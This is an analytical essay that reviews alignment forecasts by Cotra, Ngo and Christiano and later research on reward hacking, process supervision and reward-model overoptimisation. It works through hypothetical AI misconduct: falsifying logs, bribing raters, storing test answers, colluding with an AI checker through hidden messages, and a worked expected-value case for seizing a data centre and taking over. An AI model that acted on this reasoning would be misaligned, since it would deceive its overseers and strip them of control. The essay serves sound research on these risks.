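Another passage in the same Cold Takes appendices is much less reassuring about automated rewards. Because Magma's servers generate and record Alex's reward, Alex might exploit security weaknesses to get around the people in charge of it. It might alter the record of its actions before evaluators see it, interfere with their scoring software, or bribe an employee to change the reward. Krakovna and colleagues had made the same general point two years earlier, that any reward exists physically, in a computer's storage or a person's head, and a system that acts in the real world may be able to change it.

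Cotra is unsure whether Alex would do such things in the laboratory, and how often. She calls the idea "more speculative" than softer ways of exploiting human biases, for two reasons. First, people would find this behaviour more blatant and frightening than flattery, so if they discovered it they would probably impose a large penalty or retrain the model more thoroughly. Alex would know this, and whether it took the risk would depend on its motives. A model that cared only about immediate reward might go ahead, while one with longer-term aims might hold back. Second, good security could make such opportunities rare, or it might be easier to get reward in more normal ways, which would still involve plenty of manipulation.

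She still counts the weaknesses as a reason to expect Alex to play the training game. If Alex exploited one, even as an experiment, the high reward would immediately strengthen whatever inclination led it to try, and a later penalty might not undo the change.

This argument about reinforcement applies to any grader, but Cotra's three examples all involve people, who read the record, enter the scores or take the bribe. She doesn't describe a model that rewrites a test or changes a game's score. Rewriting a test would closely resemble her examples because it changes the system that produces the reward, but writing code that recognises the tests and returns stored answers would not, because it leaves that system unchanged.

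Her reasons for caution also apply less well to programming tasks. A model may rarely have an opportunity to tamper with its reward when the reward sits on a secured server, but it has one in every episode if it can edit the files that contain its own tests. Since 2024, developers have reported coding models rewriting tests. A reader of the appendix could have seen this as a possibility, but the appendix classed it under computer security and marked it as speculative.

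Neither passage forecasts that models will game unit tests. The general argument in the main text is a stronger basis for that forecast. Cotra writes that honesty can do as well as playing the training game only if training contains no situations in which Alex could realise that dishonesty or manipulation would raise its reward. Even a few exceptions would make it worthwhile for Alex to keep looking for more. An incomplete test suite creates such a situation, and she expected developers to combine human feedback with automatic signals from code. The prediction follows from these points, but she did not spell it out in 2022. Her example of a model gaming unit tests comes from the 2023 interview.

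## What the forecasts said about profits, discoveries and other measured outcomes

Only one of Alex's laboratory tasks, business advice, clearly uses an outcome metric, but such metrics become much more important after Magma releases Alex and keeps training it. In a footnote, Cotra suggests that the rewards at this stage might be more human feedback, more automated signals and more "outcomes-based signals". Her examples of the last are the computing efficiency of the chips Alex designs, the performance of the new models it trains, whether experiments bear out its hypotheses, and how much money it makes for Magma per day.

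These measurements differ in how much of the world they involve. Magma could test a new model on its own servers, much as it would run a test suite. Measuring what Alex earned today depends on customers, banks and accounts, all of which Alex can now affect.

### Why Magma falls back on crude measures

In Cotra's scenario, Magma might release hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex, each able to read thousands of pages in a few minutes. The copies design better chips, improve their own software and earn money for more hardware, so they soon become more numerous and more capable. Cotra compares Magma's researchers to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. The researchers can no longer judge how many widgets a factory in Tulsa should make this quarter, so they reward Alex based on whether people seem better off and whether profits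 are going up.

People therefore still do the grading, by reading the profit figure and deciding on a reward. They are like the boss in Cotra's earlier comparison who relies on sales volume, except that they no longer understand the business. Under her footnote, Magma could also feed the figure straight into training without anyone reading it, and she doesn't choose between the two arrangements.

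### From persuading people to controlling the figures

In the laboratory, Alex gains undeserved reward mainly by influencing what evaluators think of its work. After release, Alex can interfere at every step that turns a month's profit into a reward: Alex does business, the accounts record it, people read the accounts and enter a score, a data centre stores the score, and training uses it.

In one of Cotra's examples, Alex makes Magma's supply chain more efficient from day to day but less able to cope with a rare shortage. The efficiency figure is correct but doesn't include the added risk, and people tend to neglect risks of that kind.

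Alex can also falsify the records. By then it has written almost all the data centre's code and designed almost all its hardware, so when people ask for logs or bug reports, it can give them impressive documents unrelated to what is really happening. A careful auditor who relied on these documents would reach the wrong conclusion, and a script that used them would calculate the wrong reward.

If Alex took hostage the people who enter the rewards, they would enter high scores despite knowing that things had gone badly wrong. Alex could also seize the data centre, edit the stored number and defend the building against anyone who tried to change it back. Its reward would then no longer depend on profits or on anyone's opinion of them.

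Cotra says Alex's choice would depend on what it had come to care about: the stored number, the number that certain people enter, or those people's belief that Alex is doing a good job. She expects most of these aims to eventually lead Alex to seize control of whatever determines its reward.

It may seem strange that Alex would go to such lengths when it could just earn more money. Cotra's answer is that training only works if Alex can always get more reward by doing better, so people can't give it the maximum all the time. Alex could give itself the maximum. Suppose that rewards run from −1 to 1, that Alex averages 0.7 under human control, and that a takeover attempt brings 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. (These numbers are only an illustration.) If the attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected reward is

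p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

In Cotra's scenario, the AI model Alex expects a higher reward from attempting a takeover than the 0.7 it would get by carrying on with its work only if the attempt's chance of success is above 0.85. It therefore does better by working when the chance is 60% and by attempting a takeover when it is 90%. Magma, the company training Alex, can punish failed attempts but not a successful one, because Alex would then control the rewards. Cotra thinks that punishing early attempts would probably teach Alex to be patient.

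The same calculation would apply if Magma's staff graded all of Alex's work by hand, and Cotra argues that Alex would probably seek control even if it cared about something other than reward. The takeover therefore doesn't strictly depend on outcome metrics, but they let Magma keep training Alex, and keep believing that nothing is wrong, long after its staff have stopped understanding the work.

### Three rewards in Ngo's paper

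Ngo and colleagues give three hypothetical examples of how rewarding AI systems for real-world results could go wrong as the systems take on more complex work.

| What the system gets rewarded for | Predicted misbehaviour | Is the measurement false? | Who is deceived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making money on the stock market | Illegal market manipulation | No, the profit is real | Other traders |
| Producing novel scientific findings | Selective analysis or falsified data | Yes, the finding is spurious | Whoever accepts the finding |
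| Developing widely used software | Addictive design | No, people really do use it | Perhaps nobody |
| Developing widely used software | Biasing the measures of user feedback | Yes | Whoever relies on those measures |

One kind of market manipulation they mention is spoofing, in which a trader creates a false appearance of demand by placing orders it intends to cancel. If fake orders push a share from $100 to $101, a system that already holds 10,000 shares can sell them for an extra $10,000. A supervisor who looks only at the system's bank balance sees the correct amount but not how the system made the money.

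For scientific findings, Ngo and colleagues predict p-hacking, which means trying many analyses and reporting the ones that happen to work. By convention, researchers often call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Someone who runs 20 independent tests where there is nothing to find has a

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

chance of at least one such result. A program that paid for every significant result would reward this, and a reviewer who never heard about the other 19 tests might do so too. The paper doesn't specify who or what decides that something counts as a finding, so the example works for either kind of grader.

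The wording of these examples changed between versions. In August 2022, Ngo wrote about what AI systems would "learn to value". The revision more cautiously describes what might gain them the most reward, since a trading system may get the most reward by breaking the law without having acquired any lasting desire for money. A later section of the revision argues separately that training could produce such lasting goals. The August report had already named making money as a goal that is useful in many settings and could therefore extend beyond a single training episode.

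The examples fit a little awkwardly into the revised paper, which assumes a reward function learned from human feedback. Its introduction suggests that they might fit if people reward a model both for useful results and for appearing harmless and ethical. On that reading, a trading system has to make money and hide how it does so, and it succeeds only if its supervisors miss the manipulation, even though they measure the profit correctly. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that closer scrutiny might expose much of the misbehaviour, but expect this to become harder as systems learn what their supervisors look for.

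### Christiano's two stories

Cotra and Ngo already knew of the concern about measured results from the work of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Cotra names Christiano as the biggest influence on her views about alignment, and Ngo's August report cites Christiano's scenarios in which AI systems gradually erode human control.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are hard to measure. If you want to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, you can find out what works by trial and error, but that is much less help if you want Bob to work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants. Christiano draws similar contrasts between reducing reported crimes and reducing actual crimes, and between increasing wealth on paper and increasing real control over resources. Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies,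 so he expects it to widen the gap between what society can measure and what it wants.

In his story, companies start by serving customers well, as measured by profit, and end up manipulating them, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Police forces create a false sense of security and suppress complaints. For a while, people notice these problems and improve the measures. Eventually that work also becomes too complicated for them, and they have to hand it over to systems that pursue measures of their own. Cotra's 2021 example of a model trained to maximise quarterly profit is very similar to the company example.

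Christiano treats profit, crime statistics and people's sense of security as the same kind of target, although the last is a human judgement and the others are records. He cares much more about whether something is easy to measure than about who or what measures it.

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that an AI system whose goal is good sensor readings could tamper with the sensors and ignore the world. He asked whether Christiano imagined systems that really pursued profit or the appearance of prosperity. Christiano replied that, in futures where people fail, he typically expected them to prevent blatant tampering for a long time. Most ways of corrupting a sensor involve intermediate steps that a weaker AI could recognise and penalise. He thought this protection would eventually break down, but quite late. His median expectation was that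 people would avoid catastrophe altogether.

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) describes such a breakdown. "Outer" alignment concerns whether the training objective is the right one, not whether the system ends up pursuing it. In the story, people first train AI systems to produce factory designs that look good to them. Then the factories become too complicated to understand, and people judge them by whether shareholders get paid, customers like the products, and the numbers in investors' accounts go up.

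In the early failures that follow, people believe reported results that are false. A financial adviser puts a client into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to produce an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications so that everything appears to be fine.

The remedies work well for years. People impose a large penalty when they discover fraud, even much later, and they correct the original audit figures. They add satellites and hundreds of cameras. The systems learn to avoid anything that would look suspicious a year from now, which for a long time means behaving well. But other AI systems build and maintain more and more of the sensors, and people lose the ability to tell whether a factory is making widgets or weapons. Finally, machines disable the sensors or feed them false data, too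 quickly for anyone to detect.

This is the clearest case among these texts of a catastrophe that depends on measured results, although human judgement still matters in it. Christiano explains that the systems in the story keep trying to make things look good to people who judge with machine assistance. He also calls the story somewhat pessimistic about alignment and somewhat optimistic about society's competence, so it isn't his best guess about the future.

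### Rewarding the plan or the result

If measured results are easy to corrupt, developers could judge a system by how it works instead of by what it achieves. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought, made this case three months before Cotra's scenario appeared. It describes outcome-based training as adjusting a whole system to improve its final results, and process-based training as dividing the work into steps that people can understand and supervising each one. Engineers could not launch a thousand James Webb Space Telescopes and keep the design that did best, so they expected the telescope to work because they understood the steps that went into it.

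One example is an AI that advises a business on trades, hiring and product launches. Outcome-based training rewards decisions that look good in hindsight, as measured by returns. Process-based training teaches the adviser to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help examine them.

Suppose the adviser proposes a product in January and the company closes its accounts in December. If the reward is the profit reported in December, training favours anything that raises that figure, including bribing the accountant. If the supervisor instead scores the plan in January and gives no later reward for the plan's results, the adviser gains nothing from a bribe in November. It can still gain by making the plan sound better than it is, which is how Alex deceives its evaluators in the laboratory. Process supervision removes a reason to tamper with results,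 but it relies more heavily on people's judgement of plans.

In a post for Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun expected outcome-based systems to game their evaluations eventually, if necessary by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions. They also acknowledged that training a whole system on one measure can almost always improve that measure, which is a serious practical problem for more structured approaches. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones. Stuhlmüller and Byun thought it was still undecided which approach would win.

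Under their distinction, human ratings can be outcomes too. One of their outcome-based systems is a search engine trained to find documents that users rate highly. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* traces Karnofsky's later version of the proposal mainly to Christiano, and also to Stuhlmüller and Byun's post. Researchers now also call the idea MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). The system learns to pursue only immediate reward, and its overseer considers the long-term consequences when setting that reward.

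### Final answers and effects in the world

Researchers soon tested process-based training on school mathematics, where "outcome" means only the final answer, which a program checks against an answer key. A model can still reach the right answer by bad reasoning in this setting, although it can't raise its score by bribing an accountant or tampering with a camera.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of the two approaches on a task in ordinary language. Jonathan Uesato, one of the lead researchers, had helped Cotra outline her scenario and commented on a draft of Ought's post. The team used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems, with 7,118 for training and 1,319 for testing.

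In the purest outcome-based version, the researchers gave the model five worked examples and had it generate 96 solutions to each training problem. They kept the solutions with the right final answer, trained the model to imitate them and repeated the procedure. In the simplest process-based version, they trained the model to imitate complete solutions written by people.

Uesato and colleagues also trained two kinds of scoring network to choose among the model's solutions. One learned from whether each solution reached the correct answer, and the other from people who marked the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. They call both reward models, although the answer key supplied the labels for the first.

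They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with the right answer, how often people found at least one faulty step.

| Training | How the researchers chose a solution | Wrong final answer | Faulty step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Network trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
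| Imitation of human solutions | Network trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then reward for right answers | Network trained on answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitation, then reward from network trained on answers | Network trained on answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reward from network trained on steps | Network trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The top two rows show the main finding. The methods get about the same number of answers wrong, so anyone who checked only the answers would think them almost equally good. But for every 1,000 problems, the outcome-trained model would give about 150 right answers with faulty reasoning, and the imitating model about 90.

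These figures are rough because the two people who checked 200 right answers from each model often disagreed. Counting only the steps both objected to lowers the 19.8% to 7.9% and the 11.4% to 4.8%, while counting steps either objected to raises them to 31.7% and 18%. Rewarding right answers did no visible harm to a model that had first learned from human solutions, as long as a scoring network chose among its answers.

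The network trained only on final answers agreed more closely with people's marks for individual steps than with the answer-based labels it had learned from. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their dataset, and say that such simple problems can't be used to study some safety questions. The experiment supports the concern that a correct result may hide bad work, but it can't test Christiano's or Cotra's prediction that systems will corrupt the measurements.

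Later research has mostly kept to the narrower question. In OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), a network trained on individual steps picked correct solutions much more reliably than one trained on final answers, though OpenAI didn't know whether this would hold outside mathematics. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that outcome rewards also give no credit for sound reasoning when the final answer is wrong. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that training on final results can raise accuracy while making the reasoning worse.

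Developers who reward individual steps often use a neural network to judge them, which leaves the reward open to bias and hacking (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, *Beyond Outcome Verification*, 2026). Pronesti and colleagues propose checking the steps with fixed rules where possible. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), Jia, Rakhlin and Xie argue from a mathematical analysis that the observed advantage of step-by-step supervision probably comes from weaknesses in current algorithms. Their result is about how hard it is to learn from each kind of reward, and a system that learns efficiently from a bad measure will still do the wrong thing.

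In practice, developers have relied heavily on rewarding final answers. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they train reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning on automatically checked results, but still use plenty of human feedback. Most research on such training still rewards only the final answer, according to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026).

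## What the forecasts said about reward models and AI graders

Developers who reward the steps of an argument need a way to grade those steps, and they often use a second neural network. The 2021–2022 forecasts describe three ways of using neural networks in grading, which are easy to confuse because one language model could do all three.

In the courier firm example, a reward model scores the route planner's code by imitating the marks programmers gave to earlier code. An AI assistant points out that the code skips customers on islands, and a programmer then decides the mark. An AI grader compares the code with written criteria and decides the mark itself.

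| Role | Who or what sets the reward | How the reward can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A network fitted to human ratings | People rated earlier work wrongly, or the network imitates their ratings badly |
| AI assistant | A person who has read the assistant's comments | The assistant misses or conceals a fault, or the person ignores a good comment |
| AI grader | A network applying its own reading of the criteria | The wording of the work sways the network, or the network cooperates with the model it is grading |

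Cotra and Ngo both base their forecasts on training methods that already used reward models. They discuss AI assistants mostly as a possible remedy for bad supervision and write very little about AI graders that work alone.

### The automatic part of human feedback

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. They followed the standard method for human feedback and fitted their reward model to more than 64,000 choices that raters made between two summaries of the same post. They could later send new summaries to the raters, retrain the reward model and repeat the process.

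A reward model can score a summary without anyone reading it first, so this kind of human feedback is automatic at the moment of scoring, much like a test suite. But a test suite applies rules that somebody wrote down, while a reward model extrapolates from a sample of opinions. A live rater who sees the same odd trick 50 times will probably become suspicious, whereas a reward model will give it the same score every time until developers retrain it.

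Stiennon and colleagues used the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, which discourages summaries unlike those the reward model has seen. For example, if training makes a summary 100 times more likely, the penalty is β × log 100, or about 4.6β.

The study also compares a learned reward with a hard-coded one on the same task, a comparison missing from DeepMind's list of loopholes. Researchers had long scored summaries with ROUGE, a formula that counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries chosen for a high reward-model score to summaries chosen for a high ROUGE score. This supports Cotra and Ngo's view that human feedback improves on simple automatic rewards. The test favours the reward model a little, because human preference decided the comparison and the model had learned to predict it.

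Cotra's baseline includes training with a reward model, so much of Alex's human feedback would ordinarily pass through one. But she describes Alex gaining undeserved reward by influencing its evaluators' beliefs and feelings. She doesn't consider that Alex might instead learn to exploit quirks of the reward model, which could differ from anything that would fool a person.

### The claw and the summaries

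Two experiments show how differently a reward learned from people can fail. Ngo and colleagues cite both.

One example on DeepMind's list is a simulated claw that Christiano and colleagues trained with human feedback in 2017 to grab a ball. The claw hovered in front of the camera, and the people supervising it thought it was grasping the ball and rewarded it. A reward model that copied those supervisors perfectly would have made the same mistake. More ratings from the same viewpoint would only have confirmed the error, though a second camera might have helped.

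The summaries failed in the other way. Ngo and colleagues report that training against Stiennon and colleagues' reward model improved the summaries at first, but that further training for a higher score made them worse. People who read these summaries could see that they were bad. The problem was in how the reward model imitated their judgement, so retraining it on their choices among the new summaries would address the problem directly.

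Showing the winning output to the original raters is a simple way to tell the two failures apart. The error is the raters' if they still approve, as with the claw, and comes from the reward model if they object. Both failures can occur in one project, and the researchers may also disagree with the raters. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, hired raters gave high marks to work that the researchers thought was fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular checks. Their raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

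Ngo's August report already contained the claw example, and the revised paper adds reward models to the forecast. It predicts that models with situational awareness could choose actions that exploit known biases and blind spots "in humans" or "in learned reward models". In the second case, AI systems would knowingly game an automated grader, though one shaped by people's ratings.

### Measuring how a reward model fails

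In October 2022, three months after Cotra's scenario appeared, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which measured the effect that had spoiled the summaries. They needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers for the proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

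They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged, but the answers that come out differ from its usual ones, and the size of the difference is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With 1,000 answers to choose from, this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9. Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of KL and found that the gold score closely followed

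best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The number α describes how quickly real quality improves at first, and β how strongly the proxy's faults pull it down later. Both depend on the proxy. Taking α = 1 and β = 0.25, purely as an illustration, the best-of-n formula gives these values:

| Answers to choose from | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
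| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, picking from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than picking from 10, even though the proxy's score, which is all a developer would normally see, goes up the whole time. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

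Simple random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both the true score and the noise follow the same bell curve centered on zero. On average, half of any high proxy score is then noise, so answers that score 4 have an average true score of 2, and answers that score 6 have an average of 3. The higher-scoring answer is still better on average. For true quality to fall as the proxy score rises, either the noise must follow a more complicated pattern or the search must be finding answers whose proxy scores are systematically too high.

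Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than guessing. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, but collecting four times as many did. The penalty for drifting from the original model acted like stopping the training early, and at any given distance from the original model, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

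Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and expected the larger one to overoptimise faster, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. Cotra and Ngo had also expected more capable models to exploit flawed rewards more, and Pan and colleagues had seen larger agents do so in several of their simulations. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and neither model was close to understanding that it was in training, whereas most of the danger in the forecasts comes from models that do understand this. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every increase in size makes reward hacking worse.

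The experiment also leaves out the failure that worried Cotra most, which is human raters being wrong, biased or open to flattery. Its gold scores stand in for human ratings and count as true by definition, so everything that goes wrong comes from the automatic copy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an automated grader can fail without any human mistake, but it doesn't measure how much worse the results get when people are mistaken too.

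Later work still builds on the study. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls it the closest forerunner of its own attempt to work out how much performance is lost to overoptimisation, and points out that the study found no explicit law for the number of comparisons. It also notes that Rafailov and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in 2024 when they trained models directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. Overoptimisation can therefore occur without a reward model, because the model being trained can itself overfit to a limited set of human choices.

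### AI assistants as a remedy

Cotra leaves advanced versions of debate and amplification out of baseline HFDT, along with recursive reward modelling. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. In amplification, a person works on a hard question with AI help on its parts. Recursive reward modelling uses AI systems trained on easier evaluations to help people make harder ones.

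Cotra excludes only "advanced" versions of these ideas, by which she means methods that let supervision keep up so reliably that AI systems in training can't find ways to deceive their supervisors. She says the boundaries are fuzzy and that even baseline HFDT will probably contain simple elements of them. Her example is WebGPT, a model that answers questions by searching the web, which arguably amplifies its users because they can put questions to an AI. If Magma gave its evaluators an assistant that caught some of Alex's lies and missed others, her scenario would still seem to apply, and Alex would have a reason to learn which lies the assistant missed.

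She saw no strong evidence that the reliable kind was feasible, and her appendices give several reasons for doubt. Debate and amplification both try to split a large claim into smaller ones until each is as uncontroversial as the claim that ice floats in water. Nobody had shown that this could be done for a question like "Is this action helpful, honest and harmless?" The only systematic study of debate she knew of, which used people in place of AI models, concluded that dishonest debaters often had a winning strategy. Even a method that worked might require more computation or data than baseline HFDT, because acquiring knowledge may be easier than explaining it. Companies in a race would then be tempted to skip it.

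Cotra names AI supervision as the most important possible exception to her argument. If AI developed more gradually, models almost as intelligent as Alex might already exist, and they might supervise it better than people could. But she calls turning this into a workable strategy "far from straightforward". The supervisors would have to be very capable themselves, so there might be little time to get the method working before models became too capable to control.

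Ngo was more inclined to recommend AI-assisted supervision. Ngo's August report describes it as the main proposed solution and argues for automating human supervision. The revised paper describes a version in which developers use human feedback to train an assistant that criticises the main model's answers in plain language, so that raters notice faults they would have overlooked. It reports mixed results so far. The longer-term hope is to supervise work that people can't evaluate directly, and eventually to have early, very general AI systems produce and check methods for aligning their more advanced successors. A later version adds that there is no consensus on whether such methods will still work on AI far more capable than people, but finds some reason for optimism in the experiments.

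### When one model supervises another

Both authors also considered what might happen if the supervisor were as untrustworthy as the model it supervised. Cotra mentioned a family of methods that reward different copies of Alex for exposing each other's lies, and she thought all of them would need a great deal of caution.

One reason for such caution, given in Ngo's August report, is that the copies might collude. Ngo and colleagues repeat the warning in the revision and argue that collusion is possible even when one model's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a checker earns 1 point for every lie it exposes and the writer loses 1. A checker that cares only about points will report every lie. But a checker with aims that extend beyond training may keep quiet and give up the point if it expects to achieve more of those aims when people trust and release both models. The two models could even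 hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text.

One objection to the collusion worry is that a checker that keeps quiet gets less reward, so training should push it towards reporting. Cotra uses the same reasoning to argue that a benevolent Alex would come under constant pressure to play the training game. For collusion to last, the checker would have to keep quiet only rarely, or wait for a case where silence loses it little reward but matters a lot. That is possible, but harder than fooling a supervisor who can't see the problem.

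The forecasts come closest to predicting that AI graders will fail when they discuss collusion, but they predict it only for systems that already have long-term aims of their own. A more ordinary failure, in which a model learns what wording sways an AI judge, requires neither collusion nor any aims on the judge's part. Wang and colleagues' 2026 warning about the blind spots of AI judges concerns this kind of failure, and Ngo and colleagues predicted something very similar for reward models. Cotra's scenario comes closest to describing a language model that grades work on its own in the phrase "outputs of other models", which she doesn't explain.

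## Whether "human raters" stood for any fallible grader

Cotra expected programs to supply part of Alex's reward, but people make nearly all the mistakes that Alex exploits in the laboratory. She emphasized human mistakes because other researchers already distrusted automated reward. If that was her only reason, her argument should still work when a different grader replaces the human raters. One way to test this is to split the argument into steps and change the grader in each.

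### The argument with a test suite in place of people

Cotra gives most of the argument in a few lines of her summary. People make systematic errors, so deceit sometimes earns more than honesty. Alex is capable enough to notice this, and training pushes it to act on what it notices. Later she adds that simple safety measures would only change which behaviour pays best. As a list of premises, the argument runs:

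1. Human raters misjudge some of the model's work.
2. The model can recognise when they will do so.
3. In those cases, exploiting the mistake earns more than honest work.
4. Training favours whatever earns more.
5. Correcting the mistakes that developers know about leaves others.

If all five are true, training favours a model that behaves well most of the time and takes advantage of its raters when it can. Replacing "human raters" with "test suites" tests whether the same argument applies to automated grading.

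Test suites pass some faulty programs and can also fail good ones. For example, if someone worked out the expected van routes before a bridge on them closed, a planner that avoids the bridge will fail the test.

These mistakes also repeat, which makes them more useful to a model than random ones. Suppose a rater should give 1 to true answers and 0 to false ones but gets 10% of them wrong at random. True answers then average 0.9 and false ones 0.1, so training still favours true answers. If the rater is instead always wrong about one subject, false answers on that subject average 1, and training favours them. A test suite that runs the same inputs every time gives the same program the same result, so nearly all its errors repeat.

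Whether a model can recognise a test suite's mistakes depends on whether it can read the test files or has to work out from its failures what the tests check. A model can also exploit a mistake without recognising it, as the boat in Coast Runners did when it found its high-scoring loop by trial and error. That is reward hacking, but a model is playing the training game only if it understands what it is doing.

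A model can earn more reward by exploiting the mistakes of either human raters or a test suite, but in different situations. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. Alex discovers that the Earth goes round the Sun, and it gets more reward for hiding this than for saying it. The honest answer loses reward even though Alex has done the task perfectly, and this will happen more often as Alex learns more. A test suite whose expected answers are right doesn't penalise a correct program, so a model gains from cheating mainly on tasks that it can't solve or that would take it a lot of effort.

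So if the set of tasks stays fixed, a model that improves has less incentive to cheat on its tests and more to mislead people who know less than it does. Developers can restore the incentive to cheat by setting harder tasks, and Cotra assumes that Magma trains on ever harder ones.

The most disputed premise is that training favours whatever earns more reward. It is equally plausible for every grader, because the training update uses only the reward value.

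The last premise is the most sensitive to the change of grader. Cotra considers a scheme in which better-informed people grade how honest Alex is with less-informed people. For example, twelve-year-olds grade its answers to nine-year-olds, and fifteen-year-olds grade its answers to twelve-year-olds. The scheme is meant to teach Alex to always be honest, in case someone better informed is grading. Cotra expects Alex to realise that the sequence must stop somewhere, and to act as if the best evaluators Magma can hire are grading everything. It would avoid lies that those evaluators could catch but continue to tell lies that they couldn't.

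Developers could do something similar with a hidden second test suite. A model that expected the second suite would stop storing answers to the visible tests, but could still gain from anything both suites missed. For some tasks, however, a program can catch almost every error. If the task is to sort lists, a script can generate new random lists for every attempt and check each result exactly, which makes stored answers useless. Switching to exact arithmetic similarly stopped the theorem prover from using rounding errors. Magma has no comparable way to remove its evaluators' political beliefs. The premise is therefore very plausible for people, true of most test suites, and false of some other programmatic checks.

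### An example with 100 coding tasks

The following numbers are constructed for illustration. Of 100 coding tasks, a model can honestly solve 60. It could fake another 20, for instance by storing the expected answers, and it can do nothing about the remaining 20. A pass earns 1, a failure earns 0 and a detected fake earns −1. If the chance of detecting a fake is p, each fake again earns 1 − 2p on average, and the mean reward over all 100 tasks is

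0.60 + 0.20(1 − 2p)

An honest model gets 0.60, so faking pays when p is below one half.

| Chance of detecting a fake | Mean reward with faking | Mean reward without faking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The same formula applies whether a person or a program does the detecting, but the value of p depends on the detector. A suite that only compares outputs with expected answers can't detect a fake that produces those answers, so p is 0. A programmer who opened the file would probably notice 50 stored routes but might miss something subtler. A script that searches the code for stored answers would always catch undisguised ones but miss any disguise its author hadn't thought of.

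An average p above one half is also not enough. Suppose the grader catches 95% of fakes on ten of the 20 tasks and only 10% on the other ten. A model that fakes all 20 averages 0.59, slightly worse than an honest one. But a model that can tell the two groups apart will fake only the ten that the grader checks badly, and will average 0.68. The ability to recognise the grader's weak points helps as much when the grader is a test suite as when it is a person.

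Developers could raise the penalty. If a detected fake costs k points, faking pays only when

p < 1 / (1 + k)

With a penalty of 9, faking loses reward on average even if the detection rate is just above 10%. But a large penalty doesn't deter fakes that the grader never detects, and it lowers the reward for honest work if the grader sometimes mistakes that work for a fake. With a 2% rate of false alarms, an honest solution earns 0.98 − 0.18 = 0.80 on average, and the honest model's mean reward drops from 0.60 to 0.48. Training would then discourage honest solutions that look unusual.

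Cotra also considers raising p by planting false opportunities to cheat and penalising Alex for taking them. She thinks this would make Alex more careful, since it couldn't always tell a trap from a real opportunity. But Alex might discover a security flaw that depends on hardware facts that nobody at Magma knows. Nobody could have planted that opportunity, so Alex could exploit it fairly safely. This reasoning applies to any grader whose designers know less than the model does.

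### What works only on people

Some of Alex's methods would not work on a compiler, because a compiler's output does not depend on how likeable the program's author is. Cotra suggests that Alex could make itself seem kinder, more hardworking or more deserving of sympathy and moral consideration, or adopt its evaluators' favourite political and philosophical positions. She compares this to a barista who earns bigger tips by being charming. Reward models and AI graders may respond to some of these methods, because they have learned from human ratings or human writing.

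Political bias affects what people ask for as well as how they judge it. Cotra notes in a footnote that Magma has to please customers and other outsiders, so it may train Alex not to offend them. Even evaluators who knew that an offensive answer was true might then mark it down. A test suite could apply a similar rule, such as rejecting answers that contain certain words, but someone at Magma would have to write it.

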